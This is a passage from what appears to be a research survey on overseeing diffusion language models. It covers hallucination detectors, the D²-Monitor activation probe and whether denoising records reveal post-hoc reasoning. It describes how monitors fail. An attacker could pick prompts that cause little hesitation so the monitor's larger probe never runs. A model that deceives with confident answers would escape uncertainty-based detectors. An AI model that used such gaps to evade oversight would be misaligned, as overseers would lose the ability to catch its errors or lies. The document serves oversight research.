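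With fixed canvases, a boundary lies between tokens 250 and 260, so token 260 can't have influenced token 250. A rolling window removes this guarantee, and the two tokens probably spend several steps in it together. Only tokens at least 256 positions apart are certain never to have shared a window. For closer pairs, an overseer needs a log of when each position entered the window and when it froze.

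At each freezing point, the frozen tokens carry over as ordinary text. The unfinished positions' draft tokens, which mix intended words with noise, also carry over, and presumably so do their self-conditioning vectors, since the model uses these at every step. A reader can interpret the drafts with a list of accepted positions, but can interpret the vectors only through logged probabilities. The temperature needs no separate record, because this sampler sets it by position in the window, not by step number.

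### Starting the next block early

One Block Ahead, which Shen and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps DiffusionGemma's 256-token blocks but covers two in each pass, the current block and a warm-up block to its right. The warm-up block can attend to the current one, but not the reverse. When the current block is finished, the warm-up block takes its place and a new warm-up block begins.

The current block therefore develops as if it were alone, and later text still can't influence earlier text. Shen and colleagues note that processing two blocks together changes the rounding of some numbers, which can alter what the sampler draws. As a result, a run with One Block Ahead may differ from a normal run with the same seed.

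A new canvas normally starts from the finished text before it, but here it starts from drafts, which changes how earlier text influences later text. Suppose that in step 3 the current block includes a patient's penicillin allergy, and the warm-up block begins a sentence recommending another antibiotic. The sampler then removes the allergy from the current block. If the recommendation survives, the final text doesn't show the reason for it, which appeared only in a draft of the previous block. The sampler can still revise the recommendation after the block moves up, so this wouldn't always happen.

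Besides the finished text, four things could move with the warm-up block, and the sampler keeps three of them:

- Its draft tokens are readable, as in a rolling window.
- Its self-conditioning vectors are again readable only through logged probabilities.
- Its denoising time, which sets the temperature, is a single number and easy to log.
- Its stability counter, which the stopping rule uses, goes back to its starting value.

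Shen and colleagues measured how much each part matters by letting the warm-up block keep only some of the parts. The middle column shows how many passes a block later saved for each pass it spent warming up while the previous block was decoded. Speed is relative to the normal sampler.

| What the block keeps | Passes saved per warm-up pass | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.25 | −2.8% |
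| Vectors | 0.32 | +1.1% |
| Tokens and vectors | 0.41 | +7.7% |
| Tokens, vectors and denoising time | 0.54 | +16.3% |

The vectors alone carry more useful progress than the tokens alone. In another test, the sampler accepted no tokens during warm-up, so the warm-up block held only random tokens. Warm-up still saved 0.32 passes per warm-up pass. A log of canvases would have shown only noise while the model was drafting the next 256 tokens in its vectors, so anyone who wants to oversee a system like this has to log the probabilities during warm-up.

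A block makes a lot of progress in that period. On the first pass after a block moved up, about 40% of its positions (roughly 102) received the token they would keep to the end, compared with 5% (roughly 13) for a block starting from noise. The share was lower on difficult maths and programming problems, where a block probably depends more on the exact content of the previous one.

Shen and colleagues also tried letting the two blocks attend to each other, so that later text could influence earlier text. This ran 21% slower than the normal sampler, and average accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 82.7% for One Block Ahead and 84.1% for the normal sampler. At least in this model, developers have no performance reason to give up the one-way order between blocks.

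Earlier methods that overlap blocks mostly target masked models, where the issue is simpler. According to Shen and colleagues, a block in such a model only has to carry forward the tokens already filled in, and the remaining masks show how far the block has progressed.

### Order between blocks only

The best argument that blocks restore oversight extends the necessity argument for chain-of-thought monitoring. With DiffusionGemma's normal sampler, a task that needs more sequential steps than one canvas allows forces the model to write down intermediate results, because only finished text reaches the next canvas. Its thinking-mode responses averaged from 883 tokens on GSM8K to 11,622 on competitive programming problems, or about 4 to 46 canvases. An overseer can be sure that each canvas was complete before the next began. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be partly why DiffusionGemma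 did about as well as Gemma 4 in their monitoring tests.

But the many passes within a canvas leave much more room for unwritten steps than a single pass does. The order of the 256 tokens inside a canvas is also not fixed by its boundary, and the acceptance log shows only some of that order because tokens are accepted in the large batches that Asaria and colleagues measured. A decision and the reason given for it can easily fit in two sentences of the same canvas. Blocks therefore restore only the order between blocks, which is a real limitation for a long response and leaves almost nothing restored for a short one.

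Thinking mode doesn't start a new canvas between the reasoning and the answer, where an overseer would most want a boundary. Canvases end after a fixed number of tokens, so the end of the reasoning will often share a canvas with the start of the answer. An operator could cut the text where the reasoning ends, discard the rest of the canvas and have the model write the answer on a new one. The answer would then depend only on finished reasoning. But the last part of the reasoning would still have developed alongside drafts of the discarded answer, and the operator would need that canvas's log to see those drafts.

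## Can the record reveal errors or unsafe output?

Researchers have built several programs that read a diffusion model's denoising record and estimate whether its answer is false. These detectors do fairly well on trivia and common-sense questions with two small open models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. It is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the denoising record, because the question, the finished text and the model's final confidence can also help predict whether an answer is wrong.

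### How researchers score a detector

A detector scores each answer, and wrong answers should score higher than right ones. The usual measure is again the AUROC, here the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is about 0.83.

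A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many errors. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 43% of the wrong answers at a threshold that flags 5% of the right ones.

Most of the tests use three sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A second language model compares each answer with a reference answer and labels it right or wrong. The papers call the wrong answers hallucinations, whatever caused the mistake.

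### Detectors that learn from labelled answers

TraceDet treats a run as a series of actions and learns which steps are best for spotting a wrong answer. In *DynHD*, Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) criticise TraceDet for averaging uncertainty over all positions, including padding. When a short answer sits on a long canvas, most positions are padding, so high uncertainty about one name barely changes the average.

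Qian and colleagues' own detector, DynHD, drops the padding and summarises the remaining entropies at each step by their mean, their maximum, and the mean of the few highest. One small network, trained only on correct answers, learns to predict from the question how these numbers should change over a run. A second network compares the actual course with the predicted one. Uncertainty tended to fall steadily in correct answers, but in wrong ones it often levelled off or rose again near the end.

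DynHD's training includes a measure of these late rises, which squares each rise. Suppose the highest entropy goes from 2.0 to 1.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 nats. The step from 0.8 to 1.1 contributes 0.09 before weighting. A run whose entropy falls at every step scores zero.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeMTS* that both methods discard too much by compressing either the steps or the tokens. DeMTS keeps the whole grid and treats it as a multivariate time series, which is a set of quantities that change together over time. Single positions are hard to compare across answers, since position 12 may hold a name in one answer and a comma in the next. DeMTS therefore sorts positions into 32 or 48 groups by their uncertainty, meaning and place in the text, then learns how the groups change and affect one another. It measures meaning using the model's internal vectors for the tokens, so it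 needs more than the visible trajectory.

The table gives AUROCs for runs of 128 steps, with LLaDA before the slash and Dream after it. The last column averages over runs of 64 and 128 steps. The first row is a simple baseline, the average entropy per token. TRE, in the fourth row, needs no training.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.546 / – | 0.548 / – | 0.646 / – | 0.578 / – |
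| TraceDet | 0.739 / 0.781 | 0.661 / 0.751 | 0.772 / 0.847 | 0.720 / 0.808 |
| DynHD | 0.866 / 0.872 | 0.843 / 0.802 | 0.815 / 0.834 | 0.842 / 0.843 |
| TRE | 0.822 / 0.839 | 0.856 / 0.806 | 0.790 / 0.777 | 0.827 / 0.811 |
| DeMTS | 0.891 / 0.889 | 0.880 / 0.846 | 0.851 / 0.879 | 0.873 / 0.874 |

DynHD's advertised lead of 12.2 points over TraceDet holds only for LLaDA. On Dream the lead is 3.5 points.

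Small differences in this table don't mean much. The DynHD, TRE and DeMTS papers share several authors, and all three print identical scores for TraceDet and the older methods. But the TRE paper used GPT-4o mini to grade the answers, the DeMTS paper used Qwen3-8B, and their test sets differed in size. The researchers probably copied the older scores from an earlier paper, in which case the rows aren't all based on the same answers. DeMTS was also tested on only 200 questions per dataset. If half the answers were wrong, an AUROC of 0.85 would have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way.

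A bigger concern for an overseer is how well the detectors work on unfamiliar questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, DeMTS averaged 0.735, DynHD 0.729 and TraceDet 0.663. DeMTS scored only 0.658 when trained on HotpotQA and tested on CommonsenseQA. So part of what these detectors learn is specific to the kind of question they were trained on.

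### TRE, a score without training

Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, avoid this problem with a formula that has nothing to train. TRE stands for Temporal-weighted Revealing Entropy. It adds up the entropy of each token at the moment the sampler commits it and gives more weight to later steps:

$$\text{TRE}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\sum_{i\in N_t}H_t(i).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $N_t$ is the set of positions the sampler fills at step $t$, and $H_t(i)$ is the entropy at position $i$ in that step. Take an invented four-step run in which a model names the capital of Australia:

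| Step | Tokens filled | Summed entropy (nats) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | . | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 2 | The, capital | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 3 | is | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.030 |
| 4 | Sydney | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.200 |

The total is 1.285, nearly all of it from the wrong name. If the model had written "Canberra" with an entropy of 0.10, the total would be 0.185, but it would also be 0.185 if the model had written "Sydney" with the same entropy. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that TRE may do worse on confident mistakes.

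Their real examples look much like the first case. When asked about a politician, a model wrote "Grant Sunab" instead of the right answer, Vince Cable. The false name came near the end of the run, with a sharp rise in entropy. Some errors like this could be mismatches between tokens drawn in the same step, as with "New Angeles". A reader might also notice a garbled name without any log.

The choice of tokens affects AUROC far more than the step weights do. On LLaDA's TriviaQA answers, the average entropy over all positions late in the run gave an AUROC of 0.640, compared with 0.822 for TRE. Weighting all steps equally still gave 0.811, and counting only the last 30% gave 0.824. The weights may add so little partly because a sampler that commits high-confidence tokens first already leaves the low-confidence ones until late.

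TRE therefore needs very little of the record. In plain masked diffusion, it needs only one entropy and one step number per token. An autoregressive model also has an entropy for each token as it is written. TRE's success shows that this kind of confidence is informative in diffusion models too, but not whether withdrawn tokens or intermediate drafts are useful.

Length could also inflate the score, because TRE is a sum. A correct answer of 20 tokens, committed one per step and each with an entropy of 0.1 nats, would score 1.05, almost as much as the uncertain "Sydney". If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, TRE would partly measure length. Weng and colleagues argue that the total amount of uncertain text is a sign of risk, but they don't report how well answer length alone would predict wrong answers.

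### Why DiffusionGemma's confidence predicted only some errors

For DiffusionGemma, the evidence is mixed. In tests by Asaria and colleagues, confidence at first acceptance predicted correct answers in maths (AUROC 0.749, 95% interval 0.602 to 0.879) but not on short factual questions (AUROC 0.471, 95% interval 0.383 to 0.544), where the interval includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The JSON task could not test this because every output was valid.

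None of the 24 wrong maths answers came from the third of runs with the lowest entropy, while 11 came from the middle third and 13 from the highest. Low entropy was a good sign of a correct maths answer, but the other two groups had similar numbers of errors. The factual questions produced only nine errors, four of them in the most confident third.

Nine errors are too few to establish the apparent conflict between the factual result and the success of TRE and the others on TriviaQA. Each question was run five times, so all nine errors could come from two questions. Even an interval that allows for repeated runs is unreliable when so few questions produce errors.

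The samplers also handle uncertain tokens differently, which could affect error detection. In the TRE study, the models had to finish in a fixed number of steps, so the sampler sometimes committed very uncertain tokens. The summed entropy of newly filled tokens rose to between 2 and 3 nats at the end of wrong answers. DiffusionGemma's sampler usually waits instead, and the average entropy at acceptance was between 0.002 and 0.012 nats. Uncertainty about a name may therefore show up as a delay rather than as high entropy at acceptance. A detector for DiffusionGemma might work better if it used the number of steps a token waited, or the token's entropy in the steps before acceptance.

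Averaging may also hide errors. A factual answer can contain several easy words and one doubtful name, and averaging over the whole answer dilutes the name's uncertainty. Finally, the model may be confident in some factual errors, since it can produce a false fact it has learned with as little uncertainty as a true one. Running TRE on a set of DiffusionGemma's TriviaQA answers that includes a few hundred errors, and logging both acceptance entropy and waiting time, would help separate these explanations.

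### Hesitation near a safety boundary

*D²-Monitor* applies a similar idea to harmful requests. It reads the model's hidden activations, not the visible tokens, so it goes beyond the behavioural record. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, average the activations over all positions at each step and give the result to a linear probe, a very simple classifier that draws a boundary between safe and unsafe. The system then works as follows:

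1. At every step, the probe measures how far the activations are from the boundary, and on which side.
2. The monitor counts the steps on which they come within a set distance of it. Liu and colleagues call these hesitation steps.
3. If there are few, the monitor takes a majority vote of the probe's verdicts over all steps.
4. If there are many, a larger probe reads the shortest stretch of the run that contains all the hesitation steps and makes the decision.

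Suppose the distances over five steps are 1.2, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, where positive values are on the unsafe side. If a distance within 0.5 of zero counts as hesitation and the limit is two such steps, this run exceeds it, because steps 2 to 4 all count. The monitor then runs the larger probe on those three steps.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on four LLaDA models of up to 16 billion parameters. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, where F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. On WildGuardMix, a set of prompts with many deliberate attacks, the better version for each model scored between 83.5 and 89.5 out of 100. On ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations, scores ranged from 87.4 to 90.4. The system beat all eight baselines in every setting in the main results.

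Token entropy and confidence, the visible signs of uncertainty, were less useful than distance from the boundary for identifying cases that needed the larger probe. With half of the ToxicChat cases counted as hesitant, the larger probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than the simple one on cases selected by distance, but only about 7 points more accurate on cases selected by entropy or confidence. An overseer who saw only the visible trajectory and the confidences would therefore lose much of the larger probe's benefit.

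The datasets label only the prompts, so a request for help with a weapon counts as "unsafe" even if the model refuses. The scores therefore show that LLaDA's activations reveal whether a request is harmful, but not whether the monitor can recognise a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker might also look for prompts that produce little hesitation, so that the larger probe never runs.

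### Does the process add anything to the endpoint?

A detector can read a whole record and still get most of its information from the end. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, using the written reasoning of ordinary language models. They make two changes to the text:

- FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning as it was.
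- REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer and keeps the rest.

The labels stay the same, so a faulty derivation still counts as faulty. A detector that assesses the reasoning should do about equally well after either change.

Several popular detectors scored differently under FORCE and REMOVE. RACE, which compares the reasoning and answers of several sampled responses, had an AUROC of 0.76 under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE on an object-tracking task with Gemma-3-27B. On difficult science questions, it scored 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE. A detector based on whether the samples agree in meaning scored 0.50 on competition maths under FORCE for all five models, but reached 0.80 under REMOVE with one of them.

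Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a simple detector, TRACT, from surface features of the reasoning such as hedging words and step length. Its scores were often identical under both changes, partly because TRACT is designed to discard the answer announcement before scoring. The researchers describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

The tests need to be adapted for a denoising record. TRE doesn't use the words themselves, so replacing the answer wouldn't change its score and it would pass FORCE automatically. A more demanding version of REMOVE would delete the entropies at the answer's positions and check whether the rest of the record still predicted the error. TRE would probably lose much of its accuracy on this version, because in Weng and colleagues' examples the entropy is concentrated in the false name.

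The most useful control compares three detectors on the same answers. The first uses only the question, the second also uses the final text and final confidences, and the third adds the denoising record. Any improvement of the third over the second measures how much the record helps beyond the question and final output.

The hallucination detectors meet this standard only in part. The main results for TRE, DynHD and DeMTS include two baselines, perplexity and length-normalised entropy, which are based on the model's confidence in the finished answer. Both are close to guessing on LLaDA's trivia answers, and none of the papers reports them for Dream. The main results include no classifier that uses only the question and the finished text. This omission matters most for DynHD, which uses the question to predict the reference course and could therefore learn which questions are hard.

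The TRE paper also makes a useful comparison with the average entropy at already filled positions late in the run. This roughly measures final confidence, although masked models may be unreliable at filled positions, as the WINO tests suggested.

| Model and measure | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, filled positions late in the run | 0.539 | 0.840 | 0.602 |
| LLaDA, TRE | 0.822 | 0.856 | 0.790 |
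| Dream, filled positions late in the run | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Dream, TRE | 0.839 | 0.806 | 0.777 |

Entropy at commitment adds a lot in five of the six cases, but almost nothing in the sixth, LLaDA on HotpotQA. The comparison is slightly unfair to the first measure, which is an average, whereas TRE is a sum.

In D²-Monitor, Liu and colleagues compared a linear probe that reads only the last step with one that reads the average over all steps. On WildGuardMix, the averaging probe scored 3.3 points higher with LLaDA-2.0-mini, 1.6 with the base version of LLaDA 8B and 1.0 with its instruction-tuned version, but half a point lower with LLaDA-1.5. When they trained the probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on OpenAI-Moderation, the last-step probe did better on both models tested. Using the intermediate steps seems to help a little on data like the training set and may not help at all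 on other data. The full D²-Monitor system does better than either probe, but it also has a larger second probe, so its lead isn't due to the intermediate steps alone.

As a text-only comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Llama Guard, a small language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on the same data. It scored 89.9 on WildGuardMix and 90.4 on ToxicChat, about the same as D²-Monitor. It did clearly better on the two datasets it hadn't trained on, scoring 80.4 and 74.5, while D²-Monitor scored at most 75.3 and 70.5. D²-Monitor's advantage is its small size, with less than 0.05% as many parameters as Llama Guard.

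The most thorough controls come from Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of LLaDA and Dream to predict whether a finished answer would be correct, and compared them with several simpler predictors. These are their best AUROCs on GSM8K:

| What the classifier reads | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states before any token is committed | 0.71 | 0.71 |
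| Entropy at unfilled positions | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Length and format of the finished text | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Hidden states at the best step | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first row mostly reflects the difficulty of the question. A probe on Qwen-2.5, an ordinary autoregressive model that saw only the prompt, scored 0.69 at predicting whether the diffusion models would succeed. The hidden states gain another 0.08 to 0.11 during denoising, and most of the signal remains when Chiu and Liu compare only answers of similar length.

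The visible entropy did no better than the first row, so in this test an overseer could learn little from a log of confidences beyond which questions were hard. This may understate how useful a visible record can be, because Weng and colleagues found unfilled positions much less informative than newly filled ones on trivia.

A signal can show that a question is hard without showing whether a particular run went wrong. Chiu and Liu also used their probe after the first step to choose the most promising of five random seeds for each JSON task, but this didn't improve results for either model. An overseer could use such an early warning to send a hard question to a better model, but not to pick the good run from several attempts.

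Even the text baseline here is weak, because it uses only length and formatting. A capable language model could check a grade-school maths answer by solving the problem again. When an overseer can check an answer directly, the record would be worth keeping only if reading it took much less work than the check, or if it revealed errors that the check misses.

### Intent and deception

These studies show that, in open models of at most 16 billion parameters, uncertainty and hidden states predict many ordinary mistakes, and hidden states can identify harmful requests. The DiffusionGemma result extends the finding about mistakes to maths in a larger model, but it is based on few errors. None of the tests measured whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

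Detectors that catch mistakes well may not catch deception, because most of them look for signs that the model was unsure. A model that has learned that the capital is Canberra but deceptively answers "Sydney" may show no uncertainty about which word to write. In the invented example, a confident "Sydney" scored 0.185, the same as the correct answer, so a detector that treats low entropy as a sign of a reliable answer would miss the lie.

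A probe on hidden activations doesn't depend on uncertainty in this way. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that used linear probes to detect deception in autoregressive models, but they trained their own probe on labels for harmful prompts, which don't distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones.

A test of deception would need cases in which experimenters know that the model had the right answer. They could first collect questions that a diffusion model answers correctly on every attempt, then give it an instruction or training that rewards false answers to some of them. One monitor would see only the final text, and another would also see the drafts and confidences. If the model was asked for Australia's capital and its early drafts contained "Canberra" but later ones changed to "Sydney", the second monitor would have evidence missing from the final text. If the model produced "Sydney"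 from the start with high confidence, the second monitor would have no additional evidence.

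## Does the record show how an answer was reached?

A detector only has to estimate whether an answer is wrong. An overseer may also want to know how the model reached the answer, especially whether the printed reasoning led to it or was written to fit an answer already chosen. The denoising record sometimes preserves a step missing from the final text, but only an experiment can show whether that step affected the answer.

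### DiffusionGemma's drafts, step by step

Most of the evidence about DiffusionGemma comes from case studies by Engels and colleagues. They built a viewer that displays the network's most probable token at each position after each step. The viewer doesn't show whether the sampler has accepted that token, so a token can look settled while the sampler is still returning its position to noise.

The simplest case is length. In the photosynthesis example, the end of the reply was visible after one step. The researchers then asked for different numbers of sentences and estimated the length of each reply from the padding probabilities. If $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of padding at position $i$ in step $t$, the expected length is

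$$\mathbb{E}_t[L]=\sum_i\left(1-p_t^{(i)}\right).$$

If six positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the estimated length is 3.5 tokens. The estimate was close to the final length after one step and nearly exact two steps later. This is not very surprising when the prompt specifies the number of sentences, and we can learn little about reasoning from it.

The question about square numbers comes closer. It asked how many there are between 400 and 800, with the answer before the explanation. The prediction for the answer changed as follows:

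- At step 3, one-digit and two-digit answers were still competing, with 12 the likeliest two-digit one.
- At step 4 it was 9, with moderate confidence.
- Over the next three steps the model filled in the square roots of 400 and 800, and the answer became 8, with high confidence.

The drafts fit two explanations. The model may have guessed, worked through the problem and corrected itself. But 400 is a square number, so 9 is the right count if the range includes both ends, and the model may already have had the right roots at step 4 and changed only whether to count 400.

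DiffusionGemma corrects some wrong answers, but it sometimes gets stuck on an early one. Engels and colleagues suggest that a correction may depend on the answer staying uncertain until the model finishes its working.

The model tends to write the skeleton of code first. When asked for a Python function that finds the longest contiguous subarray of a list, it began with the function name and the markers around the code block. It then wrote the main loop, and later filled in the tracking variables and comments that sit above parts of that loop. The researchers saw the same pattern with many other coding prompts, though they give no count. This pattern can't describe most of the order, at least among accepted tokens, because Asaria and colleagues found far more token pairs in order than out of order on HumanEval. Comments and variable names also have many acceptable wordings, so a network's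 predictions for them would stay uncertain for longer even if it had planned the whole function at once.

Sometimes the network can predict that a word will appear before it can predict where. When the prompt asked for a function that checks balanced brackets, the word "bracket" had some probability at several neighbouring positions in the function's description. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. If "bracket" has a probability of 30% at each of three positions, the sampler probably won't accept it at any of them, and a log of acceptances won't show that the network had predicted the word. Smearing did not occur when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each number is half the previous one if that is even, and otherwise three times it plus one, because the network can't predict a number there until it has the one before.

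The split between one-digit and two-digit answers in the squares example is a larger version of the same thing, called sequence smearing. The network held two copies of the same sentence, one shifted by a position. The researchers compare this to beam search, which keeps several candidate texts going at once. They find it somewhat concerning because a reader may struggle to piece the alternatives together, but in their examples the alternatives differed in spacing and not in meaning.

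The number puzzle is the most interesting case for an overseer, because the output omits a token the model used. The prompt asked for the next terms of a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, with "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. An invented example is 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. To get 5, the model has to add 2 and 3, but the finished text has no 3. In DiffusionGemma's drafts, the digit 3 appeared first, the later terms settled, and then "Gold" replaced the 3. A reader of the final text could still reconstruct this step, because the prompt states the rule. If the model had adopted a rule of its own without stating it, only the drafts would show the step.

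Engels and colleagues describe the digit as causally necessary. The arithmetic needs the value 3, but the viewer shows only that the digit came first. The network might have kept the value in its activations and not needed the draft token. Forcing "Gold" into that position from the first step and checking the later terms would show whether the token was necessary. The trick also fails in some runs, where "Gold" stays the second or third most likely token and never replaces the digit.

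All of these are selected examples. Engels and colleagues list how often such behaviour occurs, and what triggers it, among their open questions.

### Answers that are predictable early

Researchers first studied early answers to speed up generation, not for oversight. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran LLaDA 8B on GSM8K and recorded when the model's top predictions first matched the correct answer. The table gives the share of runs in which this happened within the first quarter and the first half of the steps.

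| Setting | First quarter | First half |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence order, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The program Prophet measures the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates for the answer. Once the gap is large enough, it fills in all the remaining tokens at once. This cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4.

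The paper's headline figure of 97% comes from the last row. That setting differs from the first in both order and block size, so the contrast can't be attributed to random order alone. The second row suggests that much of the delay in the first comes from layout, since the word "Answer:" fixes where the result will go but gives no hint about the sum.

These percentages also cover only runs that ended with the correct answer, so they don't give the chance that an early answer is right. A model can reach the correct answer and later change it. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) describes a maths problem for which the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but finished with 2, and calls this temporal oscillation. Li and colleagues' count excludes such runs.

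In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) use a stricter measure. They record when the final answer becomes the top candidate and stays there, and when the sampler commits it. They mainly study LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. Each run had 64 steps and 128 tokens.

| Test | Answer stable (step) | Answer committed (step) | Reasoning still unwritten when the answer became stable |
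|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench (visual search) | 6.4 | 23.7 | 89.4% |
| M³CoT (multi-step questions) | 0.9 | 7.6 | 98.1% |
| ScienceQA | 1.9 | 12.1 | 96.2% |
| V\*Bench, blocks of 8 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 1.7% |

In the first three rows, the answer stopped changing before the model had filled more than about a tenth of the space for its reasoning. A log of commitments would have placed that moment several steps too late, and 17 steps too late on V\*Bench. Correct and incorrect answers hardly differed. On M³CoT, 98.5% of the reasoning was still unwritten when correct answers stopped changing, compared with 97.1% for incorrect ones, so early stability is not a sign of a bad guess.

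The apparent improvement in the last row partly reflects what the log could capture. With short blocks, the answer's position lies outside the active block until near the end, and Kim and Choi's log has no candidate for it before then, so the answer might have been predictable all along. Accuracy was also no better with short blocks (39.8%, against 41.9% with one long block).

The sampler commits the answer before the reasoning much more often in some settings than in others. *Answer First, Reason Later* counts a response as answer-first if the answer commits before half of the reasoning printed ahead of it has committed. With LLaDA 8B on GSM8K, the rate was 15.9%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which is meant to make the model reason first, raised the rate to 24.5%. On MATH-500, with a canvas of 512 tokens, it was 73.9%.

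Canvas length also affects how much of the reasoning is written after the answer. With 256 or 512 tokens, LLaDA 8B typically wrote about four fifths of its reasoning after the answer, but with 1,024 tokens it wrote only 2% afterwards. Dream wrote 1% or 2% afterwards at every length. This may be because Dream was adapted from an autoregressive model, although the two models differ in other ways.

### Harder answers settle later

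The order can also be reversed. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) told LLaDA to print its answer before its reasoning, and built 1,000 problems to see when the answer would settle. In each problem, a few numbers are hidden in a long passage, and the model has to use them to calculate a formula. The table shows the step, out of 256, by which the sampler had filled in the whole answer.

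| Formula | Confidence order | Forced left to right |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 |

Under the confidence rule, the sampler filled in harder answers later, even though they came first on the page. This delay almost disappeared when the same network wrote from left to right, so it comes from the sampler's ranking. The network gave hard answers a lower probability (about 0.55 on average for the hardest formula and 0.99 for the easiest), and the sampler filled in everything else first.

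Models seem to solve more problems when they can settle the answer late. When the answer had to come first in the text, LLaDA solved 57.3% of the problems if it committed tokens in order of confidence and 47.2% if it committed them from left to right. The autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.8% when it could reason before answering and 29.4% when it couldn't. But a late answer doesn't prove that the model worked it out. On the hardest formula, LLaDA committed its answer at step 203 on average and got one problem out of 109 right.

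### Is the written reasoning just for show?

An August 2026 forum study, which followed up on Engels and colleagues' work, tested how much DiffusionGemma's answers depend on the reasoning it writes. The researchers took three measurements for each problem:

1. *Commitment time.* They ran the model with five random seeds and noted the step after which the answer's positions stopped changing. The median of the five is the problem's commitment time.
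2. *Dependence on the reasoning.* They held the model's own reasoning in place at every step, replaced a share of its tokens with random ones, and counted how often the answer changed. They averaged this over different shares and compared it with runs in which the reasoning stayed intact.
3. *Difficulty.* Three language models rated each problem after seeing only the question and the correct answer.

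Suppose the answer changes in 2 of 20 runs with the reasoning intact and in 12 of 20 with it scrambled. Scrambling accounts for about 10 of those 12 changes, so the answer depends quite strongly on the reasoning. If the answer changes in 2 runs either way, it evidently doesn't depend on the reasoning.

The three measures rose together, with answers to hard problems settling later and depending more on the reasoning. The researchers also tracked the entropy of the answer and of the reasoning through one run of each problem. The answer became certain before the reasoning did where scrambling had little effect, but only after the reasoning had settled where scrambling had a large effect.

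This is the best evidence so far that timing can indicate whether the printed reasoning affected the answer. If the relationship holds up, an overseer could treat an answer that settles in the first few steps as a warning that the explanation may have come afterwards. But it is a correlation across problems from four families: trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and chains of several operations. Those families differ in many ways besides commitment time. The study doesn't establish that, among runs of a single problem, the ones that commit early are the ones in which the reasoning had no effect. It also doesn't show how often this happens in everyday use, since the problems were picked for the experiment.

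Scrambling DiffusionGemma's reasoning removes the text without contradicting it, because the model treats random tokens as noise. The network can also predict the missing words, and those predictions can carry over to the next step unless the experimenter also overwrites the self-conditioning vectors. The answer may then survive because some of the reasoning remained.

An answer that doesn't depend on the written reasoning may still have taken several steps of computation. Engels and colleagues suggest that a model probably used a shallow shortcut if it converges in one step and then takes many more to write a convincing explanation. *Answer First, Reason Later* is more cautious, noting that an answer committed after a few steps has already taken several full passes through the network. Both could be right in different cases, since one pass is enough to recall a capital city but probably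 not to multiply two long numbers.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested autoregressive models by interrupting them partway through their reasoning and asking for an answer. The answers began to agree with one another in 679 of 684 runs, half of the time within the first tenth of the text. Answers taken when agreement first formed were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model was allowed to finish. Different wordings of the request also produced different answers from the same point, which suggests that the request was forcing an answer the model hadn't yet reached. Adding "Answer:" to a diffusion model's canvas could have a similar effect.

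### From "settled first" to "caused the rest"

Suppose the working in the squares example settles and the answer then changes from 9 to 8. The working may have caused the change, but the same record could arise in at least three other ways.

The question may have determined both the draft and the final answer. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) ran versions of LLaDA and Dream 20 times on each question, for 32,000 runs in total. When outputs settled early, the reruns nearly always agreed on the final answer, though sometimes that answer was wrong. The link between early settling and agreement was not significant for GSM8K. Measurements from a single run predicted whether other runs would disagree, with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.753 from the model and dataset alone. If 20 runs with different drafts all reach the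 same answer, the particular words of any one draft probably did not decide it.

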